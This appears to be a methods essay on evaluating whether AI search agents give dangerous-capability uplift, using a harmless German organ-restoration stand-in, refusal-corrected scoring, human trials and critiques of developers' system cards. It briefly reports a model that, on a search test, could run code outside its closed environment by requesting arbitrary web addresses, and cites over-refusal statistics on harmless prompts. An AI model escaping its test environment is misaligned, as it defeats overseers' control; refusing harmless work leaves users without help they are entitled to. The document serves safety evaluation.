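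The experts who fill in this form for the hazardous case need authorised access to that case. The completed form is also sensitive because it describes what kind of document to look for, and publishing a stand-in that matches it would reveal the same description. One solution is to give the question writers several profiles, only some of which match a real concern, and have them write harmless questions for all of them. The evaluator can then publish every result without revealing which profiles match a real concern. This takes more questions, but the writers never need to see anything dangerous.

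At least two experts should then separately rate how well each stand-in matches on each feature. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study of whether a model helps non-experts plan attacks, used a helpful rule for disagreements. It brought in another expert whenever two scores on an 11-point scale were three or more points apart. The public report can give the experts' qualifications, their average ratings and how often they disagreed, without describing the hazardous case.

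### Separating language from web coverage

The next step is to make matched English and German versions of each question's evidence. XBCP did this with machine translation but apparently left its distractors in English. A test closer to the risk would start from real German documents, use human translators who know the subject, and translate the distractors too. The agent would then search either an all-German or an all-English collection, with the question in English in both cases.

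The evaluator also needs results from the live web, where pages may be badly indexed or missing. Suppose the agent scores as follows:

| | English evidence | German evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed collection | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| Live web | 58% | 30% | 28 points |

The 8-point gap comes from reading German and matching an English query to German text. The other 20 points probably come from the search engine's weaker coverage of German sources, and a better search tool could recover much of them.

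An evaluator can't translate the live web, so the live questions need documents that already exist in both languages, such as some patents and manufacturers' manuals. These are probably easier to find than a parish archive's notebooks, so the live test may understate the difficulty. Running both language versions in the same week and saving the pages makes it less likely that a change to a website will be mistaken for an effect of language.

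### Three ways to answer the same questions

The test then needs human participants, and the most informative comparison has three conditions: people who can't read German use a search engine and a translation tool, the same people use the agent, and the agent works alone.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found an especially large gap between models working alone and people using them. In the study, 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of patients and said what might be wrong. Three language models, working alone, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using those models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home.

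In the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because people left out symptoms. Even when a model did mention one, users often left it out of their answers. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with simulated patients, but the simulations scored higher than real people and predicted their results poorly, so an evaluator can't save money by having another model play the novice.

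People with some training may get much more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. This may differ from Bean's result because the students probably knew which symptoms mattered, though the cases and models may also explain the difference. Participants should therefore resemble the people the claim is about. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum level of relevant education for most of their subjects, and invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants. For the organ test, suitable participants might be people who have done some woodworking but have never repaired an instrument.

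Amazon's study had three groups. One wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second, another worked without the model throughout, and the third had the model from the start. On at least one subject, the model's effects on new plans and on revisions went in opposite directions, so an evaluator who measures only one effect could miss the other. However, nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from having more time.

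A search test can avoid that problem by changing the order and using new questions in the second session:

| Participants | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | set A, search and translation | set B, agent |
| Quarter 2 | set B, search and translation | set A, agent |
| Quarter 3 | set A, agent | set B, search and translation |
| Quarter 4 | set B, agent | set A, search and translation |

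Practice and differences in difficulty between the sets then affect both conditions about equally. Someone who learns the word *Abstrakte* from the agent may still use it later without the agent. If this seems to have happened often, using only the first session gives a cleaner comparison, but with half the data.

*Data extraction from machine-translated versus original language randomized trial reports* (Balk, Chung and colleagues, 2013) is a good precedent for testing people who can't read the sources. Researchers extracted data from Google translations of ten medical trials in each of five languages they didn't speak, and fluent speakers supplied the answer key by reading the originals. The researchers also extracted data from ten English trials, which showed how many mistakes they made without a language barrier. A search test should include some English questions for the same reason.

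Translation tools have improved a lot since 2013. *Physical rehabilitation approaches for the recovery of function and mobility following stroke*, a medical review, used Google Translate to read some papers, and a Chinese speaker who checked a random tenth of the data taken from them found no serious errors. The comparison group should have a current translation tool, or the agent will get credit for something people can already do for free. The tool should only translate text, because one that also answers questions would itself be an AI agent.

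The comparison group also needs controls like those in the Active Site trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that secret AI use by a comparison group or a mid-trial model update can distort the result. Supplying the computers, logging searches and keeping the same model version throughout help reduce these risks.

### Marking more than the answer

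A participant or agent may answer one question correctly despite searching poorly. Before the test, experts can list the documents a competent restorer would need, then score the share each participant or agent found. They can also plant an error in the fixed collection, such as a drawing labelled with the wrong organ's name, and count how often people notice it before using the measurements.

It is harder to measure whether a novice would believe an answer. Ackerman and colleagues had experts rate each response for accuracy and completeness, and estimate from 0 to 100 how likely an ordinary user would be to accept it. An evaluator with real participants can instead show them a mix of right and wrong answers and ask which they would act on.

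Suppose half of the agent's answers are right, and novices accept 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 56%

A novice who accepted everything would be right 50% of the time, so this novice's judgement adds only six points. An expert who accepted 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones would be right 90% of the time. The agent is therefore much more useful to the expert, even though its score hasn't changed.

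Participants should also record their best answer and their confidence at regular intervals, as they did in the Scale AI and SecureBio study. Zhang and colleagues found that completely confident participants were right only about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it. Repeated answers show when the agent stops helping. In most of the study's task sets, people with AI kept improving as they worked.

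The experts who mark the work shouldn't know who used the agent, but they may be able to tell from the writing. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and more often contained step-by-step lists. A short form with fixed boxes for the answer, the sources and any doubts would hide much of the difference.

### Keeping refusals apart from failures

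An agent that declines to answer may know the answer perfectly well. Counting its refusals as wrong answers measures what a user would get today, while leaving them out gives a better idea of what the model can do:

raw score = correct answers / all questions

refusal-corrected score = correct answers / questions not refused

If a model refuses 35 of 100 questions and gets 39 of the other 65 right, its raw score is 39% and its corrected score is 60%. The corrected score assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, which may be harder. Without that assumption, we know only that its ability lies between 39% and 74%.

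SecureBio used scores corrected for refusals when it tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On one restricted biology test, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost nothing. Claude Opus 4, an older model, had a higher corrected score but refused over 90% of the questions. Because Opus 4 answered so few questions, the comparison is weak evidence of which model is more capable. SecureBio marks such results with a warning on its charts.

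Some refusals also contain part of an answer. On one task, GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused in 23% of attempts, but usually still submitted something partly correct. The evaluator should therefore record whether the model refused and, separately, how much useful information it gave.

SecureBio's *BioTIER* benchmark (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measures refusal directly, using 542 prompts written by 15 experts. Models should refuse 398 of them for general users and answer the other 144, which are harmless but sometimes close to a risky subject. Across 52 models, the share of prompts correctly refused ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts. A cautious model may therefore refuse some harmless technical stand-ins, so even the organ test should report refusals separately.

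Refusal rates can change quickly. Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May 2026 and again on 2 July, with the same prompts and marking:

| Model | Refused in May | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

If a search test had run in both months, changes like these could have looked like gains or losses in ability. Reports should therefore list the test date and the active safeguards with every score.

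BioTIER doesn't completely separate refusal from inability. A panel of three models does most of the marking, and it counts a response as a refusal if it gives only general or related information instead of what the user asked for. A model that doesn't know the answer may respond the same way. Developers have still adopted the benchmark, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar definition of refusal. BioTIER also gives models no search tools, and it doesn't yet test prompts in other languages or judge the quality of answers. It is best used alongside the harmless search test, which measures ability on questions that most models have no reason to refuse.

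### How many people to test

Suppose people with search and translation tools answer 30% of the questions correctly, and the evaluator wants to be able to detect a rise to 50% with the agent. The usual aims are an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference (the significance level). With two separate groups and one question per person, each group needs

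n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 93 people

The 0.4 is the average of the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and power, respectively. Detecting a rise to only 40% would take about 356 people per group. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, which would raise the required group size from 93 to about 158.

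Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people, but by less than it might seem, because someone who is good at searching will tend to do well on all of them. If r is the correlation between one person's answers and m is the number of questions each person answers,

people per group = 93 × [1 + (m − 1) × r] / m

| Questions per person | People per group if r = 0.05 | People per group if r = 0.2 |
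|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 93 |
| 5 | 22 | 33 |
| 10 | 13 | 26 |
| 20 | 9 | 22 |

With r at 0.2, the number can't fall below about 19 per group, however many questions each person answers.

Testing the same people in both conditions reduces the number of people needed even more, because a good searcher scores higher in both, so differences in skill largely cancel out. If each person answers m questions in each condition, the test needs roughly 93 × (1 − r) / m people in total. With five questions in each condition and r at 0.2, that is about 15 people, compared with 52 if the conditions use separate groups and each person answers ten questions.

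Fifteen people is too few, though, because the formula assumes that the agent helps everyone equally. Such a small group also may not represent novices in general. The questions are a sample too, so if everyone answers the same ten, recruiting more people makes the result more precise for those ten questions but not for other searches. A safer plan would use forty people, a pool of a hundred questions, and a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between questions.

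*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a laboratory protocol with volunteers, concludes that uplift studies should aim for a rich description of how AI changes people's work rather than for statistical power. Description is the best use of a pilot with five people, but an evaluator who has to say whether the agent adds 5 points or 25 also needs numbers. A larger trial can provide those numbers and still use search logs and interviews for the description.

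### Access, private questions and publication

Outside evaluators often get little time with a new model. SecureBio had the GPT-5.5 versions from 2 to 9 April, with the developer's biological content filters switched off. A week is enough to run the agent alone but rarely enough for a trial with forty people. Before access begins, the evaluator can prepare the questions and marking rules, and even test the comparison group. But if everyone is tested without the agent first, the order of sessions is no longer balanced, and practice could make the agent look more helpful than it is.

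Most of the questions should stay private, since publishing them invites contamination. BioTIER's developers give access on request and hold back unused prompts to help detect leaks. SecureBio also licenses private biology tests to several AI developers. However, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, acknowledge that nobody yet knows how such scores translate into real-world risk. In search tests, every live query also sends part of a question to a search company. To limit this exposure, the evaluator can use some questions only with the fixed collection, running them on a computer with no internet connection if the model's weights are available.

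Privacy makes it harder for outsiders to check the work. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers may withhold sensitive details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms in the report what it saw. For a search test, the division might look like this:

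| Detail | Public report | Independent reviewer only |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | number, format and a typical example | full set and answer key |
| Stand-ins | all profiles, and experts' agreement on the match | the hazardous case and which profiles match it |
| Model | exact version, safeguards, tools and limits | sensitive details of special access |
| Participants | recruitment, relevant skills and number who dropped out | anonymised session records |
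| Results | all three conditions, margins of error and refusals | names of subjects where safeguards are weak |

Marshall and colleagues found a subject on which most models answered every prompt they should have refused. They followed the last of these practices and published the finding under a code name.

McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state what result would show that a model has or lacks a given ability, and whether they decided this before the test. In one hypothetical example, a score below 60% is strong evidence that the ability is missing, but a higher score is only weak evidence that it is present. A search test could set a similar rule for the difference in performance between people with and without the agent.

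STREAM covers benchmarks more fully than trials with people. For trials, *Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for reporting the participants, the task, the comparison, the size of the effect and the limits of the finding. A completed template for the organ test might read: "Among forty people with some woodworking experience and no German, the agent raised the share of correct answers to questions about German organ workshops by 20 percentage points (95% range 6 to 34), compared with search and translation tools, over two sessions in one month. Applying the result to other languages, more experienced users or a newer agent would need more evidence."

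## Deciding how much weight a score should carry

A developer deciding how to safeguard a model has to consider even a well-worded result alongside other evidence. Developers have been weighing evidence about search since February 2025, when OpenAI released Deep Research and had to judge whether an agent that browses for long periods was more dangerous than a model that doesn't.

### Browsing in OpenAI's 2025 decisions

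OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rated the agent a medium risk for chemical and biological weapons because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. The rating would have been high if the agent could meaningfully help novices, which OpenAI thought its models were "on the cusp" of doing. OpenAI tested the agent with and without browsing, but discussed browsing largely as a problem for its tests. If an agent can look up the answer to a reasoning problem, a high score doesn't show that it can reason.

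OpenAI dealt with this sensibly in its cybersecurity tests, which used puzzles whose solutions are sometimes online. It made a generous estimate that included attempts affected by leaked material, and still no model reached the high-risk threshold. An inflated score can support a reassuring conclusion if it is still too low to cause concern.

Five months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) put the company's next browsing agent in the high category. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several small improvements together could put a model over it.

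One of those improvements was in search. SecureBio picked ten very hard biology questions that depend mainly on searching the literature, for example because only one paper contains the answer. The agent answered four correctly, while the earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. On 15 hard virology questions of a kind that web searches rarely answer, the agent got none right, which was no better than o3. Two virologists who spent about ten hours with the agent found its citations and links more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach.

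The comparison on ten questions is weak evidence by itself. A model with a 15% chance on each question would get at least four right about one time in twenty, and SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually failed. Other evidence was less worrying. Experts who tried the agent thought that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills, and that its mistakes could delay even semi-experienced people by months. OpenAI didn't say how much the search results had influenced its decision.

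OpenAI tested the agent's multilingual ability by having a model translate a set of expert tasks into other languages and comparing the agent's scores. The test involved no foreign-language searching, so an agent could do well on it and still fail to find a German workshop notebook.

### What decides the findings in 2026

By 2026, developers were reporting search scores mainly as evidence of general capability. Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, like the June one, puts its search tests in the capabilities chapter, separate from the risk findings. The same chapter covers other languages with GMMLU and MILU, which test knowledge and understanding without searching. None of the tests is designed to measure foreign-language search, so a model could get much better at finding Korean or German documents without much effect on the published scores.

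| Finding on Mythos 5.1 | Main evidence | Part played by search |
|---|---|---|
| May significantly help people with basic training make known weapons | more capable than earlier models that Anthropic already treated this way | none separately measured |
| Can't replace the rare experts needed for new weapons | expert red teaming and a team exercise | participants generally had web search |
| Can't replace Anthropic's researchers | everyday use by staff, and a capability index | at most, one ingredient of the index |

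Anthropic calls its automated biology tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a decision about models this capable, so it relies on experts' experience with the models. The experts found Mythos 5.1 very reliable for reviewing literature, but they also found that it rarely produced new ideas and that its plans were over-optimistic until someone challenged them.

The model almost never invents a citation, but it sometimes misstates what a real paper found, and only someone who knows the field is likely to notice. Anthropic considered this weakness disqualifying, and it bears directly on search. A benchmark that grades only a single name or number would miss most of these errors. If the model reversed the conclusion of a real article on leather, the organ restorer could be worse off than with no article.

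The autonomy finding rests mostly on the experience of Anthropic's staff, who used the model for their own work and didn't think it was close to replacing them. Anthropic no longer runs its older automated research tests for this purpose because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them. It also combines many benchmark scores into one capability index. Mythos 5.1's index score, based on 46 benchmarks, was 162.0, with a 95% range from 158.2 to 169.0, compared with 159.5 for Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't name the 46 benchmarks in the card, so they may or may not include a search test.

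An autonomy evaluator can learn more from a problem found while preparing a search test than from a few extra points on it. While setting up Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic found that a model free to request any web address could run its own code outside the test's closed environment. Anthropic then limited the model to addresses that had already appeared in its searches.

OpenAI's governance framework, as described earlier, places literature searching in its lowest biological tier. Google DeepMind's framework uses early warning evaluations with alert thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report describes such policies as "if-then commitments", in which the developer takes a stated precaution if a model shows some ability. A developer could write such a commitment with a search score as the trigger.

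### Criticism of the developers' findings

Outside reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably can't replace rare weapons experts, but they thought Anthropic had too little evidence. Only three chemistry experts rated the model. Two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and the third gave it zero.

The team exercise was also small. In June, two pairs without a plant disease specialist beat every pair with one. In September, with five biologists, the specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Samples this small can't show whether the later model was a poorer substitute for expertise or the September specialists were better.

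The reviewers suspected that one automated test had underestimated the model. People had up to three hours to design biological sequences from a set of data, while the model had a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence comparable to METR's review of the autonomy evidence.

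Anthropic argues for relying on experts because automated tests are short and carefully arranged. Such tests may miss ways that a generally better model makes research more productive, and they don't show how hard it is to get good work out of a model in a real laboratory. Anthropic says it is somewhat uncertain about its finding, partly because the version used in the red teaming may have had worse weaknesses than the released one. It also restricted access to the model's more sensitive biology abilities, as it had for Mythos 5. That restriction answers the critics better than the ratings do, because it reduces the harm if the finding is wrong.

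A wider criticism is that developers' reports don't contain enough to support their conclusions. Ho and Berg found the methods and results of many biological evaluations so opaque that outsiders couldn't tell what the evaluations measured. Secrecy about dangerous details explains some of this, but Ho and Berg doubted that it explained everything. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) criticises companies for setting safety thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, and proposes expressing them as numbers that an auditor could check.

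Outside testing helps only partly. METR based its view of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it didn't check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. The dispute has continued with the next model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accuses Anthropic in a section heading of gaslighting readers about the risk from automated research.

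### Finding the questions that still separate models

An evaluator can get more out of a benchmark by looking at its questions individually. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, treats each model as a person taking an exam. It estimates the models' abilities and the properties of the questions together. A common version is

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and c is the chance of guessing correctly. The discrimination, a, controls how sharply the chance of success rises around that difficulty. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), c is 1/k for a multiple-choice question with k options and zero for one with a free answer, as on most search benchmarks.

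Here are three invented questions about organs, with the chances of success for a weaker model (θ = 0) and a stronger one (θ = 2):

| Question | a | b | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did a famous builder work? | 1.5 | −3 | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| How wide is a valve in a scanned notebook? | 1.5 | 1 | 18% | 82% |
| Who made an organ that two sources attribute differently? | 0.3 | 1 | 43% | 57% |

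The first question is too easy to separate the models and the third is too ambiguous to separate them well, so most of the information comes from the second. Two very different models could score almost the same on a benchmark made up mainly of questions like the first.

Ellison and colleagues at RAND used this method in the analysis of biology benchmarks mentioned earlier, and found that recent gains were mostly on the hard questions. The statistics can't show that those questions matter for weapons, because a question unrelated to weapons could separate models just as sharply. They also used a scheme for interpreting the questions, but the link to real risks is still a theory.

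Search tasks may remain useful for longer than some other tasks. *MTEB-BR* (2026) applied item response theory to 22 Brazilian Portuguese tasks for embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that a retriever can match it by meaning. The retrieval tasks separated the models sharply, while the clustering tasks and the weakest classification tasks did not. An embedding model is only one component of a search agent, so this is indirect evidence about agents.

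The method needs more models than most search benchmarks have tested. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) explains that if every model misses a question, the estimate of its difficulty grows without limit. This happens often when few models are tested. On HyperBrowseComp, none of the five models answered 244 of the questions correctly with its developer's tools. Those questions don't help compare the five models, but they are worth keeping because the first model to answer many of them will have done something new.

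A single ability estimate can also hide the difference an evaluator cares about. A model that searches very well in English and badly in German could get the same θ as one that is mediocre in both. Estimating the two abilities separately avoids this, if there are enough questions in each language.

When only a few models have been tested, a simpler rule may be enough. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* counts a question as saturated if the three most capable models from the previous half-year all answered it correctly. An evaluator can then report scores on saturated and unsaturated questions separately without fitting curves.

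### A rule for material uplift

Item response theory helps compare models, but an evaluator also needs to decide how much a model would have to help people for the benefit to matter. In the threshold exceedance framework, which Gupta and colleagues developed for Amazon's study of attack planning, evaluators set that standard before anyone sees the results. They first define who counts as a non-expert and which parts of an attack the study has to cover.

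Uplift counts as material only if experts' marks on at least one measure improve by at least 10% of the measure's range and the improvement is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Both conditions must hold when people write a plan from scratch with the model and when they use it to revise an old plan.

Suppose experts mark organ repair plans from 0 to 10. A rise in the average from 5.1 to 6.4 is large enough, but a rise to 5.8 is not. With 20 comparisons, the standard correction divides the usual 5% significance level by 20, so each comparison has to be significant at the 0.25% level.

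The framework also has supporting criteria, one of which is whether at least 10% of the model's instruction reaches expert level. The model passed that test for all four types of weapon:

| Type of weapon | Instruction rated expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | no |
| Biological | 19% | no |
| Radiological | 68% | yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | no |

The model's instruction was about equally good for chemical and radiological weapons, but only the radiological plans met the standard for material uplift. An expert's rating of the model's output was therefore a poor guide to how much it improved people's plans, and a search score is even further removed from those plans. Amazon trained the model against the radiological problem and updated its filters before wider release. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

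The model may have helped even where the last column has a "no". The rule is strict, and because it uses absolute differences, it can miss a large relative increase in an unlikely outcome, such as a rise from 1% to 8% in a plan's estimated chance of success. For biological plans made with the model, one panel of experts put the average chance of delivering the weapon at about 7%, so that measure could hardly have risen by ten points, though others could have. All these figures are experts' opinions, since nobody carried out the plans.

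For a rare but catastrophic outcome, an evaluator could add a second rule based on the ratio. Either way, choosing the rule beforehand prevents anyone from picking whichever measure gives the answer they want.

### Four uses of a search score

A search score can have four uses in a risk decision, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

| Use | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Prompting further tests | a trigger chosen in advance, larger than chance would often produce |
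| Tracking a trend | the same questions, tools, limits and marking each time, with room for scores to rise |
| Ruling a danger out | a necessary step that the model can't do even with the best available tools |
| Ruling a danger in | direct evidence that the model can do the harmful work or help people do it |

A score needs the least supporting evidence when it is used only to prompt further tests, because a false alarm wastes only time and money. Anthropic sometimes omits uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. A large jump in a model's foreign-language search score would be a good reason to run the trial anyway.

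Changing the model that grades a benchmark's answers can create a false trend in the scores. When Anthropic ran DRACO, it had to replace the grader because the original was no longer available. The benchmark's developers had found that changing the grader could shift scores by 10 to 25 points while leaving the ranking the same. An evaluator who plots old and new scores on one graph should therefore regrade the old answers with the new grader.

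Even an accurate trend can make a rising risk look normal. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises developers for comparing new models with earlier AI rather than with what people could do without AI. If five releases in a row each gain three points, none looks alarming, but the total gain is 15 points. OpenAI avoided this mistake with ChatGPT agent by considering the small steps together. A human baseline, measured once and kept on the graph, would make the total gain visible.

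To rule out a danger, a score must be lower than any that a dangerous model would plausibly get. Anthropic has such a threshold for an internal test in which a model diagnoses problems that the company's engineers once solved. It thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, so a lower score is evidence against that ability. Nobody has established a similar threshold for a search benchmark. OpenAI warned in both of its 2025 cards that its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Ruling out uplift is even harder, because when a model scores low, people without it may still do worse.

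To conclude that a model is dangerous, evaluators need evidence from much more of the task than searching. In a test of online influence campaigns, for example, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range linked to a higher risk tier, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated. That caution was reasonable, but if a developer always discounts a test's alarming results, the test can no longer warn of danger and needs replacing.

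A developer can apply stronger safeguards without confirming the danger, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the risk chapter in an earlier Anthropic card, Anthropic's policy since February 2026 has put less emphasis on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall risk. A search score then counts as one piece of evidence among others, but outsiders have a harder time telling what would have changed the decision.

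Some invented numbers show why high and low scores deserve different weights. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model provides material uplift on some task. Among models that do, 95% get a high search score, but so do 80% of those that don't, because nearly all new models search well. Then

P(uplift, given a high score) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 23%

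P(uplift, given a low score) = (0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.20) ≈ 6%

The high score barely changes the evaluator's opinion, while the low one changes it a lot, but only if the testing is good. If weak search tools caused 15% of the models that provide uplift to score low, instead of 5%, the chance of uplift after a low score would be 16%, hardly below the estimate before the test.

### Scores that rise with general capability

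One argument for paying attention to search scores is that they reflect general capability as well as search skill. Models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others, which is why Anthropic can combine 46 benchmarks into a single index. If more capable models are also more dangerous, any unsaturated benchmark gives some warning, and a search test is quick to run. Anthropic's worry that biology tests may miss the effects of general improvements supports this argument.

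But if the search score matters only as a sign of general capability, an index built from dozens of benchmarks is a better sign and could replace it. Search scores can also stop reflecting general capability when developers train small models specifically to search. Few evaluators would conclude that AREX-2, the small model mentioned earlier, was more dangerous than every larger model that scored below it on BrowseComp in 2025.

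General capability also predicts risk unevenly. Mythos 5.1 had a slightly higher index score than Mythos 5, but biology experts who tested both rated Mythos 5.1's uplift as equal or lower. The index ranges overlap, so the two models may be equally capable. Gupta and colleagues advise testing each type of weapon separately because their results varied so much between types.

A search score adds the most information when it differs from what the model's general capability would predict, and very little when it matches. If a new model answers 70% of a set of questions that rely on German sources, while others with similar scores on a general capability index answer about 30%, the extra 40 points are evidence of an ability that the index doesn't capture.

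### Two invented models

Suppose an evaluator has 200 questions about German organ workshops, with matched English and German versions of all the evidence. Two new models, Alder and Birch, have the same predecessor. Alder searches well only in English, while Birch searches well in every language tested. In an earlier test, people who couldn't read German answered 25% of the questions with a search engine and a translation tool when the evidence was in German. Nobody has yet tested people working with any of the three models.

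| Condition | Predecessor | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| English evidence | 70% | 78% | 79% |
| German evidence | 28% | 31% | 72% |
| German evidence, better retriever | 52% | 55% | 74% |
| German evidence, all documents supplied | 70% | 76% | 80% |

Each score has a margin of error of about six or seven points. A system card that reported only English search scores would make Alder and Birch look the same.

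The claim to test is that the model would help people who can't read German find technical details in German sources. Alder's three-point gains on German evidence could be chance, so they show no clear trend and are no reason to run a new trial. But the low score of 31% doesn't rule out uplift. Alder reads German well when it has the documents, and a better retriever raises its score to more than twice what people managed without the model. If nobody ran a trial with the predecessor, which had nearly the same ability, Alder's small gain is no reason to skip one now. The evaluator could write: "Alder showed no clear improvement over its predecessor at finding German evidence, but it answered 55% of the questions with a better retriever, so these results do not rule out substantial help for people who can't read German."

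Birch's gain of 44 points with the standard retriever is far too large to be chance, and the questions, tools and marking were the same for both models. With the better retriever the gain is 22 points, so anyone could already have got about half of the improvement by changing the predecessor's search tool. Neither gain shows that novices would recognise the right answer or could use it to repair an organ. The evaluator could write: "Birch is much better than its predecessor at finding German evidence, which justifies a trial with people who can't read German, but its score does not show how much it would help them complete a project."

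If a real threat depended on documents that were equally hard to find, the developer could strengthen Birch's safeguards during the trial. For Alder, the evaluator should ask for a retest whenever a better multilingual retriever comes out.

Neither result supports a finding on autonomy. For Birch, the evaluator could add a recommendation to rerun any autonomy test that the predecessor failed because it couldn't find foreign-language information.
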